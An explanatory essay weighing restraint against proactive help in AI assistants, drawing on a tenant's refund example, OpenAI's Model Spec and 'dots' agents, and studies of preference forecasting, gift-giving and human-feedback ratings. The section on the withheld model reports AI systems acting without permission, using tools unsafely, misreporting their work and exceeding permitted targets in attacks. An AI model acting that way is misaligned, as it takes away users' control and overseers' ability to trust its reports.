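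## The view that assistants should keep to what was asked

Advocates of restraint think an assistant should stay within its scope, meaning the actions that the user's request and permissions authorise. If the assistant sends Marta's claim because nearly every tenant in her position would send it, it treats a good prediction as permission. Marta probably wants her money back, but she asked for a translation and hasn't asked anyone to write to her landlord.

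### Consent and control

A friend who has Marta's spare key might see the heating letter on her table, guess correctly that she would like the refund, and ring the landlord about it. Marta may be grateful and still want her key back, because she let him in only to water her plants and he could have rung her first.

The calculation of when to act, ask or wait doesn't account for this complaint. It favoured sending Marta's claim because there was a 97% chance she would welcome it. Across a thousand tenants like her, sending every claim does slightly more good in total than asking first, because it spares everyone a question. But thirty tenants who didn't want a claim sent discover that an assistant has demanded money from their landlord in their name. An advocate of restraint thinks those thirty still have a grievance, despite the larger total, because a one-line question would have protected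 them.

Consent can't cover every detail. Someone who manages a building can usually order routine repairs without ringing the owner, but can't sell the building. When Marta asks for a translation, she leaves the choice of words to the assistant, and she probably wouldn't expect it to ask before correcting a misspelt street name. The scope of a request therefore includes whatever it ordinarily involves, though people will disagree about borderline cases. Writing to the landlord is clearly out of scope, because it commits Marta to a position with someone she has to keep dealing with.

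Marta might also decide not to claim the €300, perhaps because her landlord let her pay the rent late in January. That may be a poor reason, but it is her money, and running her own life includes making some poor decisions. The loss of control is easier to see when it accumulates. If an assistant settled fifty small matters a week, each exactly as Marta would have, her life could be well run but she could lose track of it, so that when her landlord mentioned her letter, she wouldn't know which one he meant.

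Help can also imply a low opinion of the person receiving it. If Marta has spent a year learning the language, she may want to write the claim herself with a dictionary, and giving her a finished draft implies that she can't. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* found that unsolicited help can feel threatening even when it is useful, and this implied judgment may be part of the reason.

Restraint also makes an assistant easier to predict. If it does only what Marta asks, she can hand it a confidential letter without wondering what else it will do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a related reason for writing down default rules. A model could in theory work out some of these rules from general principles, but people would then find its behavior harder to predict.

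An assistant that acts on its own idea of what is good for someone is also hard to correct. Marta can correct a mistranslation by pointing to the sentence. But if the assistant decided that she needed more sleep and held messages that arrived after midnight until breakfast, she would notice only that her nights were quieter. If she found out and objected, the assistant might take her irritation as further evidence that she was tired. If it treated her instructions as binding, it would stop when she told it to.

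A better assistant would make fewer mistakes, so the worries about predicting and correcting it may fade. The argument from consent would still apply, just as the friend with the key should have rung even though he was right about everything.

### Four kinds of proactive act

A proactive assistant offers help or acts without a specific request. This covers at least four kinds of behavior, and the arguments for restraint don't apply equally to all of them.

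| Act | Marta's refund | If she doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteering information | Telling her about the Friday deadline | She skips a sentence |
| Offering to act | Asking whether to draft the claim | She says no |
| Taking a reversible step | Saving a draft among her documents | She deletes it, if she knows it is there |
| Taking an irreversible step | Sending the claim | She has to explain herself to the landlord |

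The case for restraint is a weak objection to volunteering information. Telling Marta about the deadline leaves the decision to her, and she can't make it otherwise because she doesn't know there is a refund to claim. Anyone who cares about her right to run her own affairs should want her to know. An assistant that only answers questions also helps people most when they already know what to ask, so Marta would lose €300 if it said nothing, while a tenant with a lawyer would lose little.

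An assistant can also mislead a user by saying nothing. If it has pointed out the deadline in each of Marta's last nine official letters and doesn't mention one in the tenth, she will reasonably assume that the tenth has none. In that case, predictability is a reason for the assistant to mention deadlines every time.

There are exceptions, because people can't unlearn what they've been told. Suppose Marta asks only for the date of an appointment in a hospital letter, and the assistant adds the survival rate for the illness named at the top. It would have been better to say that the letter also names a diagnosis and ask whether she wants an explanation. Here an offer is more cautious than adding the information, although it comes later in the table.

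An offer leaves the decision with Marta, and its main drawback is that it takes her attention. Whether a reversible step is acceptable depends largely on who can reverse it. OpenAI's 2025 document describes a user who asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and loses every file on it. Moving the files to a folder would have been reversible, but only for a user who knew which folder. If the assistant puts Marta's appointment in a calendar she shares with her flatmate, he may change his own plans before she removes it. The assistant can justify a step like this if it tells her at once and she can undo it quickly.

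OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that is difficult or impossible to reverse. All the arguments for restraint apply fully here. Once the landlord has received the claim, Marta can approve of it or regret it, but she can no longer stop it from being sent.

### What developers write down

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made the changes because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation. So OpenAI doesn't want its models to keep to the literal request.

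OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide what is good for people either. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects both extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases its users didn't foresee, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI's model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its forecast of the user's decision as the decision itself. This argument from consent would rule out sending Marta's claim based on a 97% forecast alone.

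OpenAI gives the model more freedom when it is only supplying information. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the assumption and lets the person correct it. thezvi reports that OpenAI also wants the model to check with users when it sees a new opportunity they might want. Under this guidance, the assistant could mention the refund deadline, say it is assuming Marta still wants to save money, and ask whether she would like to claim.

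The rules become stricter when the model acts for someone. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a model arranging a business trip to London. The model first proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours to arrange everything. It must then never exceed these limits, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. If a much better hotel brings the total to $4,010, the model can't simply book it.

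Vague permission doesn't let the model do much more. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model isn't allowed to invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee. Even if a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices of under $5,000 without asking, that doesn't authorise every such payment, since the supplier's bank details may give the model reason to stop.

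OpenAI's rule about private information sets a different limit on both reversible and irreversible acts. If a user has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants, the model should mention dietary restrictions but leave out the pregnancy. A helpful explanation she didn't request could reveal something she wasn't ready to tell them.

In one example, a user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby for under $20, and the model can see from an old order confirmation that the user has a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI counts it as a mistake to place the order without mentioning the allergy, or to add a note about it for the restaurant without asking. The model should instead find a restaurant, mention the earlier order and ask whether to add the note. Thezvi agrees with the principle but finds the example odd, since pad thai normally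 comes with crushed peanuts, and he complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. He has a point, because asking is clearly right when the user is there to answer, but it is harder to say what the model should do if the user has stopped replying and the kitchen closes in two minutes.

Users sometimes ask an assistant to restrain them. Under OpenAI's rules, if a user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, the model should check, then order the cake if the user confirms the exception. It needn't check before ordering cupcakes for a child's class. Thezvi would let people bind themselves more firmly. The example suggests a way to make the advice about sleep acceptable. Marta could ask in advance for a reminder whenever she writes after one in the morning, so the reminder would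 be something she had requested. Whether she should be able to switch it off at two o'clock depends on whether her earlier or later request should take priority, and OpenAI's approach favours the later one.

In the revision, OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level, where nobody outside the company can override it, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Although thezvi regrets this, he passes on an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice. Anyone who bases restraint on consent should welcome the change for effects on the user's own affairs. If Marta doesn't mind an assistant reorganising her documents, nobody else needs to object. But she can't consent on her landlord's behalf, so OpenAI's other rules about harm have to protect him from side effects.

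Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, relies on a document it calls a constitution. Thezvi describes OpenAI's text as rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. Rules probably make it easier for Marta to know whether an assistant will send her claim, but character may be a better guide to the limerick, since no sensible set of rules would cover something as specific as verses about bins.

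OpenAI's revision seems to move away from that sort of help. It cut back passages that told the model to love humanity and be curious, and thezvi objects that it treated them as matters of style. Infobae reports that OpenAI removed most of its style guidance because style should follow each user's preferences, as shown by the user's comments and context. That works for length or formality, but Marta has never commented on limericks, and her context is an official letter at two in the morning. A model that waits for evidence of her preferences will leave out the limerick, even though a curious model might try it.

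These are rules for how models should behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow them, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Dots and the television

OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September 2026, show how a company can promise help before the user asks and still leave most decisions to the user. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to a user's apps, such as email and a calendar. When it has no task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research. The Indian Express reports that a dot can only read in this mode. It can't send messages, change anything in an app, or control a browser or computer.

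In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that the price of a television the user bought a few weeks ago has fallen by $300, and it checks whether the shop refunds the difference. The user didn't request this benefit, but the dot starts a refund request only after the user approves. OpenAI uses the same arrangement elsewhere. The user reviews and approves every purchase a dot completes, and a dot can draft an email and wait for approval before sending it.

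By this standard, Marta's assistant should read the small print, tell her about the deadline, offer to prepare the claim, and send it only when she says so. That seems right, and she loses very little compared with having an assistant that sends the claim at once.

Even read-only access can expose private matters, however. To detect that the television is cheaper, the dot has to read what the user bought, when and for how much. The same access could reveal that the user has been writing to a former partner or looking for another job. Users who connect an email account consent to this reading in general, before they know what the dot will find. The reading comes before any of the four acts in the table, and users can't undo it by declining the offer that follows. OpenAI lets users choose which apps to connect and has added a page where they can see and manage what dots can access. These controls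 help, but users who restrict access also limit what their dots can notice.

An assistant may also treat permission for one action as permission for later ones. OpenAI reports that dots have become less likely to ask for permission they already have, while still checking before important actions. Few people want to approve the same task every week. But if Marta approves one claim against her landlord, it isn't obvious that she has approved the next, which may be for a larger sum or come after a quarrel. Users can see what a dot is doing or watching for and delete tasks they no longer want, so those who check can correct mistakes more easily.

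The user's approval doesn't resolve every problem either. In another of OpenAI's examples, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps the organiser rearrange the shifts. The organiser can approve the new rota, but the volunteers may have arranged childcare around the old one.

The examples are also all rather practical. Dots find savings, apartments, sales leads and software bugs, which their users already want or would want as soon as they heard of them. The permissions wouldn't stop a dot from mentioning a poem it came across in its background research. But in these examples OpenAI promises to satisfy latent preferences and doesn't mention helping people form new ones.

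### The model OpenAI held back

Permissions work only if the model stays within them. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. In tests, the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, summarised in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played down the decision, telling CNBC that the model was "a little bit worse" on a few evaluations, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

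GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a model runs into difficulty. Suppose Marta asks for help with her refund claim, and the landlord's website rejects her contract number. A lazy assistant would stop there. A persistent one might find the correct number in an old email, which she would probably welcome, or log in to her bank to look for it, which she might not. If developers reward the model only for finishing, they reward either search equally as long as it completes the claim.

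The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra aren't direct evidence about unrequested kindness. By these accounts, the model overstepped while pursuing tasks that people had given it, and nobody reported that it had been trying to improve users' lives. But its inaccurate reports matter to anyone who wants assistants to act first and explain afterwards, because users can reverse a step only if they know about it. Marta will miss the deadline if an assistant saves a draft of her claim but reports that it sent it, and if it sends the claim but reports saving a draft, she will find out from her landlord that it was sent.

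OpenAI launched dots on the older GPT-6 Astra, which had done well on a test of whether models stay within their permitted limits when tasks are difficult or impossible. OpenAI built the test after some of its agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. It reports that, without the safeguards it uses in its products, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

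That is a large improvement, but the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain in simulations, as Mint also reports. A model that stays within scope on one kind of task can evidently exceed it on another, so developers who want to know whether an assistant will leave Marta's landlord alone need to test it on errands like hers.

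### How far offers can go

Someone who wants assistants to be generous can accept most of the case for restraint and have them offer unrequested help before giving it. The assistant tells Marta about the refund and asks whether to draft the claim. She gets a benefit she hadn't thought of, and the assistant doesn't draft the claim unless she agrees.

An offer can preserve a surprise if it is vague enough. Asking Marta whether she wants a limerick about the bins gives away most of the joke, but asking whether she would like a more cheerful version of that paragraph gives away less. The vaguer the offer, though, the less she knows about what she is agreeing to. That hardly matters when the worst result is a bad limerick, but it would matter a good deal if the surprise involved her landlord.

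Marta could also agree once, in advance, by telling the assistant to surprise her now and then. Each limerick would still arrive unannounced, and she could withdraw the invitation at any time. This is probably the best arrangement available for small pleasures that affect nobody else. But it might not bring her the poem, because she might not think of poetry when she gives the invitation, and she would say no if the assistant asked about poetry in particular. The assistant would then have to decide whether a general invitation covers something she would refuse if asked directly.

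Considering offers also takes attention. Suppose one offer in twenty gives Marta a benefit of 10 units, and the effort of considering each offer takes away 1. Twenty offers then leave her 10 units worse off. The assistant therefore has to choose which offers to make, and that choice influences her. If it suggests an early night every evening and never suggests a book, it will affect her life without ever acting against her wishes. Users have even more reason to care how an assistant chooses when it can also shop for them, because a suggestion that helps the user can look exactly like one that helps a seller.

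An offer is no use when the user can't answer. Suppose Marta is on a long flight on Friday, has not replied to the assistant's question, and will land after the deadline. If tenants can withdraw a claim later but can't file one late, sending the claim is now the reversible choice. If restraint matters because it keeps Marta in control of what happens to her, the assistant should send the claim and tell her when she lands. If it matters because nobody should write in her name without permission, the assistant should not send it, even though she will lose the €300. Marta could settle the question by giving permission beforehand, but only for emergencies she had thought of.

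## How well people know in advance what will benefit them

An assistant that waits for requests, or for permission given in advance, relies on its user to foresee what will help her. Marta can ask for the refund once she is told about it, but she already knew about poetry and wrongly expected not to enjoy it. If such mistakes are rare, an assistant that does what people ask and points out options they have missed will leave out little that would benefit them. If they are common, users who are asked first will often decline things that would have benefited them.

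### Which emails people want drafted

People can also be wrong about when they want help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, using 16 short descriptions of emails to a project manager at a large technology company. Each email was urgent or not, took a lot or a little effort to answer, came from an important or less important sender, and was routine or novel, with one description for each combination. In one, a vice-president wants an analysis by tomorrow morning of how a new regulation affects a product launch. In another, an administrator would like the monthly headcount at any convenient time that week.

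Fifty people who regularly handle email at work took the role of the project manager. Each saw 15 pairs of email descriptions and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft, which gave 750 choices in all. Afterwards they ranked the four features by importance.

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each email, then checked which features went with high scores. Effort had a correlation of 0.60 with the score, and in a separate analysis the odds of selection were nearly 14 times higher for high-effort emails. Urgency had almost no correlation with the score. The other two features each had a correlation of 0.24, which could easily be chance with only 16 emails. But when participants ranked the features from 1 to 4, urgency came first with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18.

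Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which overstates it. Effort came a close second in the rankings, so the participants' main mistake was to overrate urgency. The researchers also report that 20% of the reasons people gave for each choice mentioned urgency, compared with 66% of the explanations they gave at the end. But the later explanations covered nearly three times as many themes, so urgency's share of everything people mentioned rose only from about 20% to 23%.

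To see how badly the mistake would affect a designer, the researchers compared three simple rules for predicting which email a person would choose. Each rule gives the four features fixed weights.

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or novel | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all equal) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What users said | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
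| What users chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The rule based on users' statements did slightly worse than equal weights, by about nine choices in 750, but it still beat always guessing the more common answer, which was right 55.2% of the time. The rule based on users' choices got 27 more right than the rule based on their statements, a statistically significant difference. The choice-based rule had an advantage because it was tested on the same choices used to set its weights. But a machine-learning model tested on choices it hadn't seen in training reached 60.5%, which was also significantly better than the statement-based rule. The statement-based rule may also have done worse partly because of the particular weights used, since it gave urgency a third more weight than effort although participants had ranked the two almost equally.

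Nobody in the study received a draft, so it measures what people wanted, not what helped them. It shows that people were bad at describing the rule behind their choices, but not that they chose the wrong emails. That is a reason to be wary of settings pages. If Marta ticks a box for help with urgent letters, the assistant may offer to draft a one-word reply due today and ignore a four-page form due next month. She would probably give a better answer if the assistant asked her about the form.

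### Predicting feelings

Marta's mistake about poetry was in predicting how she would feel. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) describes an impact bias, which is a tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect one's feelings. One cause is that people think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. When Marta imagines the day her refund arrives, she thinks of the money but not of a late train or a toothache that same day. Another cause is that people don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened and recover, especially after something bad.

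The size of the bias depends partly on how researchers ask. Suppose Marta predicts on Monday that she will feel 8 out of 10 when her refund comes. On the day, a researcher asks how she feels in general, and she says 6 because she has a toothache. She seems to have overestimated by two points. But if she took Monday's question to be about the refund, and would still rate her feelings about it an 8, her prediction was correct. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and artifact* that such misunderstandings account for part of the apparent bias. Their meta-analysis and experiments found that people predict their feelings about an event more accurately than their feelings in general.

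Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted it, classified studies badly and miscoded some. Levine's group answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after they made the exclusions and corrections their critics recommended. Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. People awaiting an election result or an exam grade accurately predicted how strongly they would react, but overestimated how often they would feel that reaction and how much it would affect their overall mood.

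People can overestimate their future feelings and still make requests that are a good guide to what will benefit them. If Marta expects 50% more enjoyment from everything than she gets, she will be disappointed fairly often but will still rank her options correctly. Her requests will mislead an assistant only if she is more wrong about some things than others. There is some reason to expect this, because people tend to underestimate how well they will recover from large disappointments. If the same is true of small ones, she will exaggerate how much a dull poem would spoil her evening and turn down experiments that are worth the risk.

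This research doesn't provide the number an assistant most needs, which is the share of things people would be glad of that they can recognise in advance. With the payoffs used earlier for the poem, asking was better than acting only if that share was more than half for Marta. Studies of forecasting mostly measure how strong people expect a feeling to be. To estimate the share, researchers would have to record what people turn down, give it to them anyway, and see how often they are glad. They would also have to ask about unfamiliar things, because Marta has had many bills and refunds to learn from but hardly any poems.

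### Gifts people asked for

Research on gifts gives the strongest support for giving people what they request. *Give them what they want* (Gino and Flynn, 2011) reports five studies in which recipients appreciated gifts they had requested more than gifts they hadn't. Givers expected recipients to appreciate both equally, and overestimated how thoughtful an unrequested gift would seem.

*The psychology of gift giving* (Jarrett, 2011) describes a series of studies on choosing presents. In the first, nearly 200 people recalled a wedding present they had given or received, and in the second, 160 people imagined a birthday present. The third involved real choices by 90 people. Recipients made an Amazon wish list of ten products, each priced between $20 and $30 (Stanford GSB, *Give Them the Gift They're Expecting*, 2011). Some givers had to pick from the list, while others had to think of something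 else at a similar price. Recipients appreciated the listed presents more and rated them as more thoughtful and more personal.

The third study was a hard test for surprises because it excluded the ten things the recipient had just named. Another of the studies complicates the conclusion that people should simply get what they ask for. Among 107 students, recipients appreciated money even more than the items they had requested, although givers expected them to appreciate it less. The most welcome present was therefore one that recipients hadn't asked for, and it let them decide what to get.

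One reason to look for independent evidence is possible data tampering in other papers that Gino co-wrote. In *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) write that they have presented evidence of tampering in four of her retracted papers, and that Gino is suing them. The gift paper isn't one of the four.

Ward and Broniarczyk independently found much the same thing in *Ask and You Shall (Not) Receive*. They recruited 90 students from campus groups, two of whom dropped out, and paired givers with recipients. Each recipient looked at five lamps and put a favourite on a gift registry. A day later the giver saw the same five lamps, with the favourite marked, and chose one. Recipients then imagined getting the chosen lamp and rated their satisfaction out of 10. The average was 8.4 when the giver had chosen the registry lamp and 6.6 when the giver had chosen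 a different one.

Close friends ignored the registry 61% of the time, compared with 23% for more distant friends. Ignoring it also did more harm when the giver was a close friend. Recipients rated a close friend's present 9.25 if it was the lamp they had asked for and 6.36 if it wasn't. For distant friends, the ratings were 7.93 and 7.20, a difference that could be due to chance.

But the recipients had seen all five lamps before they chose, so a giver could hardly have improved on their choice by giving a different one. The experiment shows that people know which of five lamps they like best, but not whether they would have been happier with something they had never come across, as Marta was with the poet.

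### Kindnesses nobody asked for

Kumar and Epley, in *A Little Good Goes an Unexpectedly Long Way*, studied unexpected gifts. At a skating rink in Chicago, 75 people agreed to give a stranger a cup of hot chocolate they could have kept. They predicted the stranger's mood on a scale from −5 (much worse than normal) to 5 (much better). An experimenter delivered the drink, explained that the giver had chosen to give it away, and asked the recipient to rate their mood on the same scale. In another experiment, students gave each other small items such as chocolate or tea. In a third, park visitors received a cupcake either as a gift from a stranger or from the experimenter for taking part, and other visitors guessed how the recipients would feel.

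| What the recipient got | Pairs | Predicted mood | Reported mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot chocolate from a stranger | 75 | 2.73 | 3.52 |
| A small item from another student | 49 | 2.08 | 3.47 |
| A cupcake from a stranger | 49 | 2.96 | 3.51 |
| A cupcake for taking part | 50 | 2.72 | 2.86 |

The gap between prediction and report was about half a standard deviation for the hot chocolate and 0.8 for the small items. It was 0.28 for the cupcake from a stranger, just short of statistical significance, and close to zero for the cupcake as payment. Kumar and Epley conclude that givers think about the thing they are giving and overlook the warmth recipients feel at being given it. The evidence only partly supports this. People underestimated the recipient's mood by different amounts in the two cupcake conditions, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In a later experiment, people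 also underestimated the mood of recipients who got an item as part of their pay.

That later experiment comes closest to contradicting the research on gifts. One group chose an item for themselves, and the other received an item a stranger had picked for them. The group that didn't choose reported a better mood (3.63 against 2.87) and was more generous afterwards, giving an anonymous person an average of $48 out of $100, compared with $41 in the group that chose. So a stranger's goodwill can apparently benefit people more than getting the item they would have picked, at least with minor items like crackers and lip balm.

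These experiments are mostly about givers' mistakes, but one follow-up bears on whether recipients can foresee a benefit. Kumar and Epley asked 98 other people to imagine giving or receiving the cupcake in the park. Those who imagined receiving it expected a mood of 3.02, which is closer to the givers' prediction of 2.96 than to the 3.51 that real recipients reported. The researchers note that they can't compare the figures statistically because they didn't randomly assign people to the survey or the park. Still, the result suggests that even recipients find it hard to imagine how much pleasure an unexpected kindness would give them. If so, a survey asking people whether they would like small surprises will underestimate the value of those surprises.

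### Why gifts and kindnesses differ

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. The gift researchers compared presents that people had asked for with presents they hadn't. Kumar and Epley mostly compared how recipients felt with how givers thought they would feel. A surprise can please someone more than the giver expected but less than a present she had asked for.

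The circumstances also differ. People who make a wish list have a definite wish, whereas the skaters presumably weren't hoping that a stranger would bring them a drink. The givers in the registry study knew what the recipient wanted and sometimes chose something else, which can look like not listening. Jarrett reports that people appreciated requested presents more partly because they felt that the giver had been thoughtful. The strangers at the rink had no request to ignore, and the hot chocolate, unlike an unlisted lamp, didn't take the place of something the recipient wanted.

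None of the experiments varied these circumstances one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. A useful experiment would give everyone the present they had asked for and add a small surprise for half of them. That would also be the closest parallel to Marta's case, since her assistant gave her the translation and added the note about the refund. The limerick resembles the hot chocolate if it follows a plain translation of the paragraph about the bins, but if it replaces the translation, it resembles the wrong lamp and may also lead her to put the bins out on the wrong day.

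### What an assistant learns from mail and a calendar

An assistant that has read Marta's mail and calendar knows far more about her than the strangers at the rink knew about the skaters. It can often find a definite wish, such as a particular lamp she told her sister she wants. It can also check what an extra would displace. If Marta is free on Thursday, she gives up little by using a concert ticket for that night, but if she has arranged to see a friend, she would have to miss that.

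An assistant may also be able to tell from her mail when she would like a draft. Lai and colleagues suggest looking at the length of a thread, the number and variety of people on it, and whether the message contains several questions or needs only a yes. They also suggest that an offer should mention a similar earlier reply that the assistant could work from, because participants trusted AI more when it had something to copy. These guesses are reasonable, but the researchers didn't test them on anyone's real mail. They also recommend learning from which suggestions people accept. This corrects for people's mistaken accounts of themselves, but it can't reveal how someone would have felt about a suggestion she turned down.

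Knowing someone better can tempt people to override her requests. In another of Ward and Broniarczyk's experiments, 153 people read about a friend who had searched for a long time for a historic flat with classic details, then chose her a housewarming present. Her registry listed a plain, utilitarian lamp. Of the participants prompted to think of a close friend, 48% bought a classic lamp instead, compared with 9% of those prompted to think of a distant friend. They relied on what they had inferred about her taste rather than on her request. An assistant that could read her letters to the estate agent could make the same inference. Because nobody received a lamp, the experiment could not test whether the friend would have been delighted by the classic one or had a practical reason for wanting the plain one, such as reading.

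Givers seem to depart from gift registries partly for the credit. When participants expected a close friend to learn who had sent the present, 45% chose something outside the registry, compared with 28% of those who would stay anonymous. An AI assistant has no friendship to prove, but the company that sells it may want users to notice how well it is tailored to them, and a surprising suggestion shows that better than a competent translation.

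The extra pleasure of a kindness probably does not carry over to software. The hot chocolate came from a person who could have drunk it, whereas an assistant gives up nothing when it writes Marta a limerick. She may be more like the visitors who got a cupcake for taking part, who enjoyed it only about as much as other people expected. However, Steffel, Williams and LeBoeuf (2015) summarise earlier research in which putting more thought or money into a present made little difference to recipients. If people care more about what they can do with a present than about the effort behind it, an assistant's extras don't lose much by being effortless.

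A mailbox also covers some parts of a person's life much more than others. Marta's is full of bills, appointments and other people's requests, because those are what people write to her about. An assistant could learn from it that she disputes charges and forgets deadlines, which is enough to justify mentioning the refund, but it would find no evidence there that she would love the poet.

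## What preference ratings reward, and other ways to collect feedback

Developers can use ratings from thousands of people besides Marta, some of whom would love the poet too. But training has several stages, and a benefit can be lost at any of them before it changes what an assistant does, even if everyone concerned would prefer to have it.

### Where benefits drop out

Raters can reward a poem only if some of the answers they compare contain one. If the model that writes the answers adds a poem to one translation in a thousand, about 20 of 10,000 pairs will have a poem in only one answer.

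Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) call the differences between paired answers a dataset's measurable preferences in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. These differences depend on how developers produce the answers. In PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated answers from 21 models, the answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model was willing to respond. In another dataset, Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each request under instructions to express diverse values, and those answers differ more in topic. A developer who wanted to know whether tenants like to hear about deadlines could similarly have a model write one answer with the deadline and one without.

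Professional raters won't receive Marta's €300 and may not check the small print on a stranger's letter. Even people who rate answers to their own questions miss errors. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error. In two conversations, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes.

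Someone who rates a response within minutes can take the refund or the year of poetry into account only if they foresee it. The limerick has an advantage because Marta laughs before she rates it.

### A warning that loses 95% of its comparisons

Suppose none of these problems arises, one of the two answers warns about a refund deadline, and the raters are tenants who know exactly what the warning is worth to them. Comparisons can still miss the benefit, because they record which answer each rater prefers but not by how much.

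Reading the warning costs every tenant 1 unit of time and attention. It is worth 100 to one tenant in twenty, who would otherwise miss a refund, and nothing to the other nineteen. The average gain per tenant is

0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4

But nineteen tenants in twenty are slightly worse off with the warning. If each votes for the answer that is better for her, the warning loses 95% of its comparisons. The reward model fits this result by setting the difference between the two scores at

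r(with warning) − r(without) = ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ −2.9

Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to omit the warning. The difference would still be −2.9 even if the warning were worth a million to the twentieth tenant.

More generally, a warning that a reader needs with probability p has an average value of 100p − 1, so it is worth giving when p is above 1%. But it wins most of its comparisons only when p is above 50%. When p is between 1% and 50%, training on the ratings leads the assistant to withhold a warning that it should give. At p = 30%, for example, the warning is worth 29 per reader on average but loses seven comparisons in ten.

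Collecting the ratings after the deadline doesn't solve this by itself. Nineteen tenants then know that they had no refund to claim, and they still prefer the shorter answer. Hindsight can even make the result worse, because a tenant who doesn't yet know whether she is owed money, and who weighs the odds sensibly, would choose the warning, which is worth 4 to her on average.

Measuring the strength of preferences helps if the scale is long enough to record large gains. If every tenant reports what she gained or lost from the warning, nineteen report −1 and one reports 99, an average gain of 4. PRISM's participants rated answers from 1 to 100. On that scale, if every tenant gives the plain translation 80, nineteen might give the version with the warning 79, but the twentieth can't go above 100, so the average gain shrinks to 0.05. On a five-point scale, the plain translation might get 4 from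 everyone, while the version with the warning gets 3 from nineteen tenants and 5 from one. The version with the warning then loses, averaging 3.1 against 4.

The other solution is to find out who needs the warning. An assistant that reads the back of each letter can warn only the tenants who have a refund to claim. The other tenants then spend no time reading the warning, so the average gain across all tenants rises to 4.95, and the warning should now win its comparisons.

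Knowing what someone generally likes in an answer is much less useful than knowing their circumstances. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to predict which answers PRISM's participants would rate higher. Adding personal information, such as people's stated priorities or their ratings in other conversations, improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved it by 1.11. The personal information covered people's tastes and self-descriptions. An assistant would learn much more about who needs a refund warning from a heating bill.

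### What raters reward

The warning shows how ratings can go wrong, but not how often raters mark down unrequested help. To find out what raters reward, Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network to describe every pair of answers using a few of 32 possible differences. They used a language model to put the differences into words, then estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

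| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Responds directly and stays on topic | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Recommends options off the beaten path | −7 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Jokes instead of giving advice | +3 |

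The sustainability result looks most like a penalty for unrequested material. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so Movva and colleagues doubt that the raters objected to environmental concern itself. The requests had nothing to do with sustainability. A reward model could learn from such ratings to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant, just as it might penalise mentions of deadlines if raters had mostly seen irrelevant ones.

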